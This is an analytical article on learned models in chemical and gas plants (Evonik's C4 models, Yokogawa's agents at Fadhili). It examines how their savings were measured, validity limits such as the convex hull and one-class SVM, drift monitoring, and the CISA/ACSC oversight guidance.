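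Evonik's plants in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium, process hydrocarbons with four carbon atoms. Detailed simulations are too slow for an operator who has to respond to a change in the feed, so Evonik ran more than a million in advance and used them to build models that give results within seconds. These hybrid models include descriptions of the process's thermodynamics and reaction rates. The trade magazine *Chemical Processing* describes their use in two processes, a distillation that separates 1-butene from the rest of the stream and a reaction that joins butenes into larger molecules. Evonik's researchers published the method in *Chemical Engineering & Technology* on 14 October 2026, and the company announced on 9 November that it had brought the models into live operation.

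| | Fadhili | Evonik |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the learning | Trial and error in a simulator of the plant | More than a million simulations, plus physical equations |
| Reported checks | Tests of the agents in the simulator | Comparison with operating data |
| Who changes the settings | The agents | Operators, after reviewing the advice |
| Protection outside the model | Existing safety functions and interlocks | Operators' review |
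| Reported saving | 10–15% of amine and steam, about 5% of power | 6% of daily steam in 1-butene distillation |

### Learning from a simulator

In the distillation column's records, operators' past reactions reversed the sign of a response. That could not happen here because both companies trained their models on simulations, but the models can learn the simulator's errors. Yokogawa's agents relied on a model in training, since the simulator they practised in is one. Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade-press article, says the algorithm needs no predefined model, which may be true of how it chooses its moves.

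A simplified example shows how a simulator error could matter at a plant like Fadhili. Suppose a unit has to remove 12,000 kilograms of hydrogen sulfide an hour, and each cubic metre of amine solution in the simulator can carry away 30 kilograms. The unit would need 400 cubic metres an hour, but cautious operators circulate 460. An agent that trims the flow to 410 cuts circulation by 11%. If the real solution has aged and can carry only 28 kilograms per cubic metre, the unit needs 429 cubic metres an hour, so the agent's flow is too low, though the operators' would have been enough. An agent that also reads the hydrogen sulfide content of the outgoing gas can correct the flow if the analyser works.

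Engineer Live describes tests of the agents' stability and their behaviour near operating limits under a wide range of disturbances. The engineers ran these tests in the same simulator used to train the agents, so an error in the simulator would have affected both training and testing. Yokogawa then connected the agents to the plant's existing control system, CENTUM VP, to use its safety functions, and Engineer Live adds that the interlocks remained intact. However, an agent can still waste steam or let too much hydrogen sulfide through without tripping an interlock.

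Evonik reports that its models agree closely with operating data. The hybrid models that gave unprofitable settings for the vinyl acetate plant also agreed closely with operating data, so the results of following a model's advice are more informative than how well it fits the data.

### What the reported savings measure

Yokogawa calls its figures initial results and was still evaluating the system when it published them. It also reports a steadier process and far fewer manual interventions. The announcement gives no baseline, measurement period or figures for the gas the unit treated. At Evonik, daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after operators received a dashboard with the models' advice in late 2024, and the product stayed within its specification.

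A before-and-after comparison is observational, like Box's froth records, because anything else that changed when the model arrived can look like an effect of the model. Throughput is an obvious candidate. Consider an imaginary column that uses

steam = 40 + 0.6 × feed

with both in tonnes a day. At a feed of 600 tonnes it uses 400 tonnes of steam, and at 560 tonnes it uses 376. Daily steam has fallen by 6% although nobody is running the column any better. Dividing by the feed doesn't solve the problem, because steam per tonne rises by 0.7%. An engineer can instead fit the relationship to records from before the dashboard and compare later steam use with what it predicts for the same feed. The prediction should also allow for the feed's composition and the weather.

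Conditions did change in Evonik's industry. Reuters' *Evonik setzt Umbau fort* (2026) describes low capacity use and high energy prices across the German chemical industry, and says supply problems at Asian competitors temporarily helped Evonik in 2026. The feed to the 1-butene column may not have followed the industry's pattern, but high energy prices give operators a reason to save steam with or without a model. Both companies also benefit from good results, because Yokogawa sells its agents and Evonik plans to sell Oxeno, the subsidiary behind the C4 models.

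Some of the saving may come from the dashboard drawing attention to steam. Operators often make a product purer than the customer requires, as a safety margin, and the extra purity takes extra steam. A plain display of purity and steam use might lead them to reduce that margin. Comparing the model's dashboard with such a display would show how much the million simulations contributed.

The main alternative explanations for the savings at Fadhili are the weather and the composition of the gas. Cooler solution generally absorbs acid gas better, and gas with less hydrogen sulfide needs less amine. Yokogawa writes that the savings came despite changes in ambient conditions, but does not explain how it allowed for them. The savings in amine and steam may also overlap. If "amine usage" means the amount in circulation, one change would produce both savings, because a smaller flow needs less steam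 to heat it. The savings are more separate if it means the fresh amine that replaces losses.

Alternating between the old and new methods, as Luo and colleagues did at two cooling plants, would give a much clearer answer. Evonik could hide the recommendations on randomly chosen days. If daily steam use varied by 5% after correction for the feed, and the days were independent, about 11 days with the recommendations and 11 without them would give an 80% chance of detecting a 6% saving. Operators might still apply what they had learned from the dashboard on days when the recommendations were hidden, which would make the saving look smaller. This is less of a problem at Fadhili, where an agent stops influencing the unit once it has been switched off and the unit has settled.

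### From advice to control

Evonik is developing software that sends the models' results to the control system automatically. Evonik and the US software company Imubit describe a separate pilot at Evonik's Singapore site as "open-loop", which here means that the software advises and people act (Evonik and Imubit, 2026). The pilot's models estimate the remaining life of a catalyst and let engineers explore how a change would affect throughput, yield, stability and energy costs. The companies are also setting performance baselines and measurement methods before the results arrive, which prevents anyone from picking a flattering baseline afterwards. They will decide on any further use after reviewing the results.

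Good results during the advice stage can make automatic control look safer than it would be. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations and operators reject 10 that would have spoiled the product. The plant's records show 90 successes and no failures, but software that carried out every recommendation would have spoiled the product 10 times. Engineers therefore need a log of the rejected recommendations and the operators' reasons. If the reason is often something the model has no data on, such as a pump due for repair, the model isn't ready to act alone.

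Yokogawa introduced its agents in three phases, each covering more of the unit, until they controlled the core process. This limits how much of the plant a faulty agent can disturb at first. But the amine solution circulates through the whole unit, so a change in the heating column affects the column where the gas is cleaned. An agent that worked well alone may behave differently once another agent controls the neighbouring section, which is a reason to repeat the tests at each phase.

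### Keeping a model within its range

An experienced operator may notice when a recommendation is unlike anything the plant has done before, but software that acts alone needs an explicit limit on how far it can depart from past operation. In *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020) compared ways to set that limit around the training data and keep an optimiser within it.

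Most earlier work gave each variable its own minimum and maximum. As Turner and Guiver warned about polymer reactors, this allows combinations that never occurred. A tighter boundary is the convex hull, which for two variables is the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the data points. It removes the empty corners but still includes any gaps in the middle. A third option, the one-class support vector machine, is a classifier that learns where the data are dense. It accepts a setting x if

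Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) ≥ ρ

Each xᵢ is a training point with a weight αᵢ, γ determines how quickly a point's influence fades with distance, and ρ is the threshold.

Suppose a plant has run at feeds of 38, 40 and 42 tonnes an hour in one mode and 78, 80 and 82 in another. The convex hull runs from 38 to 82, so it includes 60, where the plant has never operated. With equal weights of 1/6 and γ = 0.02, the sum is 0.47 at 40 tonnes, 0.44 at 42 and less than 0.001 at 60. A threshold of 0.44 accepts all six recorded feeds and rejects 60.

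Schweidtmann and colleagues trained neural networks on eight artificial datasets, each with two variables and a known true function. An optimiser then searched for the point where each network predicted the lowest value. The table shows how far the prediction was from the true value at the point it chose.

| Shape of the data | Error with convex hull | Error with classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 8.52 | 0.11 |
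| Two circles | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with a hole | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with a hole | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Oval | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second box | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The errors with the convex hull can be large because the optimiser minimises the network's prediction, and a network may predict falsely low values where it has no data. In the banana dataset, the optimiser chose a point in the empty space inside the curve.

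Schweidtmann and colleagues propose choosing between the two boundaries by checking the data for holes and separate clusters. Their software draws a circle around every point, enlarges the circles and records which gaps persist as the circles merge. If it finds a hole or separate clusters, the engineer uses the classifier, and otherwise the convex hull. But the banana-shaped dataset has neither, so this procedure would select the convex hull, even though the hull did worst on that dataset. Schweidtmann and colleagues acknowledge that the test can identify only some of the cases in which the hull is inadequate.

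Using the classifier every time would avoid that error, but for the oval and the second box, it excluded settings that were actually better and that the network had predicted accurately. A plant that always used it would give up some savings in return for fewer surprises.

They also applied the classifier to records from a sulfur recovery unit in Priolo, Italy. Gas plants commonly send the hydrogen sulfide they remove to such a unit, which turns part of it into sulfur dioxide and reacts the two to make sulfur. The reaction uses two molecules of hydrogen sulfide for each one of sulfur dioxide, so the optimiser adjusted the air supply to minimise

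|hydrogen sulfide − 2 × sulfur dioxide|

The networks used five flows, each at four moments. The roughly 10,000 records contained several holes and a separate cluster. For one operating point, the optimiser took a third of a second to find an air flow with an almost perfect predicted ratio. Schweidtmann and colleagues had no physical model of the unit to test the setting on, so the example shows that the method is fast enough for control but doesn't show that the setting would have improved the ratio. A range limit would not have caught the false slope in Box's reactor either.

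A model trained on simulations has two ranges, the conditions the simulations covered and the conditions under which the simulator matches the plant. Evonik's engineers chose the conditions for their million simulations, and simple limits on each variable can work if such runs cover every combination densely. But simulations sometimes fail to produce an answer, which leaves gaps in the coverage. The second range may include only conditions in which the plant has actually run. A cautious engineer would start with that narrower range and extend it a little whenever measurements near its edge confirmed the model's predictions.

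### Noticing that the plant has changed

A model can become wrong even if every setting stays within its range, because pipes clog and pumps wear. Kunze, Scheurenberg and colleagues tested a monitor for such changes on a laboratory water plant (*In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing*, 2025). The plant's model predictive controller runs a pump and two valves to hold the water levels in three connected tanks. The monitor is a program for a network switch between the plant and the controller, so it can read every message without a separate computer.

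To imitate a clogged pipe, Kunze and colleagues partly closed a hand valve below the third tank. Closing it by 30% counted as a warning and by 55% as an error. The monitor measures how much the level falls over 20 readings and compares this with reference values for normal, warning and error. It runs this check only when the tank holds more than 3 litres and the automatic outlet valve is at least 80% open, because otherwise a slow fall would be normal. The researchers set the thresholds using five runs for each condition, and the monitor classified all the test runs correctly.

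Those runs began with 7.5 litres in the tank. When Kunze and colleagues started with 6.5 litres and kept the same thresholds, the monitor still detected every error, but it misclassified about 1% of normal cases as warnings and 5% of warnings as errors. They consider this caution desirable. The misclassifications occur because a lower level reduces the pressure and slows the flow, which looks like a clog.

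The same effect can also hide a fault. Suppose a tank that starts with 7.5 litres drains at 0.50 litres a second when the pipe is clear and 0.40 when it is partly clogged, and a monitor gives a warning when the flow is below 0.45. Flow is roughly proportional to the square root of the water level. If the tank starts with only 5 litres, the clear pipe drains at 0.41 and sets off a false warning. If it starts with 10, the clogged pipe drains at 0.46 and passes as normal. A monitor therefore has its own validity range, which engineers can widen by making the expected flow depend on the water level.

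A second test, which imitated a weak pump, worked almost as well. But the monitor checks the pump only when the pump is above 99% of full speed and the first tank holds between 5 and 8 litres. A plant that runs steadily at part load might never meet those conditions, so its engineers would have to create them occasionally or write a check that works during normal operation.

The monitor checks how the water responds to the pump and valves as well as whether the levels are on target, because a controller can keep a level on target while a fault develops, as the kiln's controller did with its moisture reading. On Evonik's column, the equivalent check would compare actual steam use with the model's prediction for the same feed and purity. At Fadhili, it would compare the hydrogen sulfide left in the gas with the simulator's figure for the same flow of amine. As with the kiln's water balance,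 a lasting gap would not identify the cause. Kunze and colleagues' monitor only labels the data, but they suggest that later versions could switch the controller to a different model or shut the process down.

### What official guidance asks of operators

In voluntary guidance from December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators of critical infrastructure to test an AI system first on equipment set aside for testing, then on more realistic systems outside production, including real control hardware, before continuing the tests in production. Operators should keep validating the model after that. Yokogawa's simulator tests, followed by a gradual introduction, broadly fit this advice.

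The guidance recommends different human oversight for AI that advises and AI that controls. Operators can handle a model's recommendations through their existing procedures for approving changes, much as Evonik's operators review the recommendations they receive. The guidance urges caution with systems that act directly, because a problem can grow before anyone notices. For AI that changes the control logic itself, it recommends bringing in a person when a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state triggers a review. It also warns that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills to run a plant without it. Yokogawa lists fewer manual interventions as a benefit, but intervening less also gives Fadhili's operators less practice, so they may need regular drills.

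The guidance asks operators to set performance and safety thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to include in their emergency procedures how to bypass or replace the AI. Switching off the AI may not be enough. In the amine example, the agent leaves the unit circulating 410 cubic metres an hour when it needs 429, so the fallback also has to raise the flow.

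Under the guidance, operators set their own thresholds but should compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a monitor checks a model every hour, wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of its checks, and the plant has one real fault a year. Operators would face about 88 false alarms for each real fault and might start to ignore the alarms. Waiting for three alarms in a row would almost eliminate false alarms if they were independent, but would delay the response to a real fault by two hours. Waiting would not help if one unusual feed caused all three alarms.

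Technical standards offer limited help with these choices. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that international AI standards mostly suit office IT and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that industrial plants require. The three European AI standards documents they list deal with cybersecurity, so a system could follow all three and still choose a harmful setpoint. Process plants have older functional-safety standards for physical safety, such as IEC 61511, which covers the sensors, logic and valves that shut a process down. Keeping this equipment separate from the learned software lets engineers test the shutdown without predicting what an agent will do. The sensors have to be separate too, or the shutdown could fail as the kiln's moisture alarm did.
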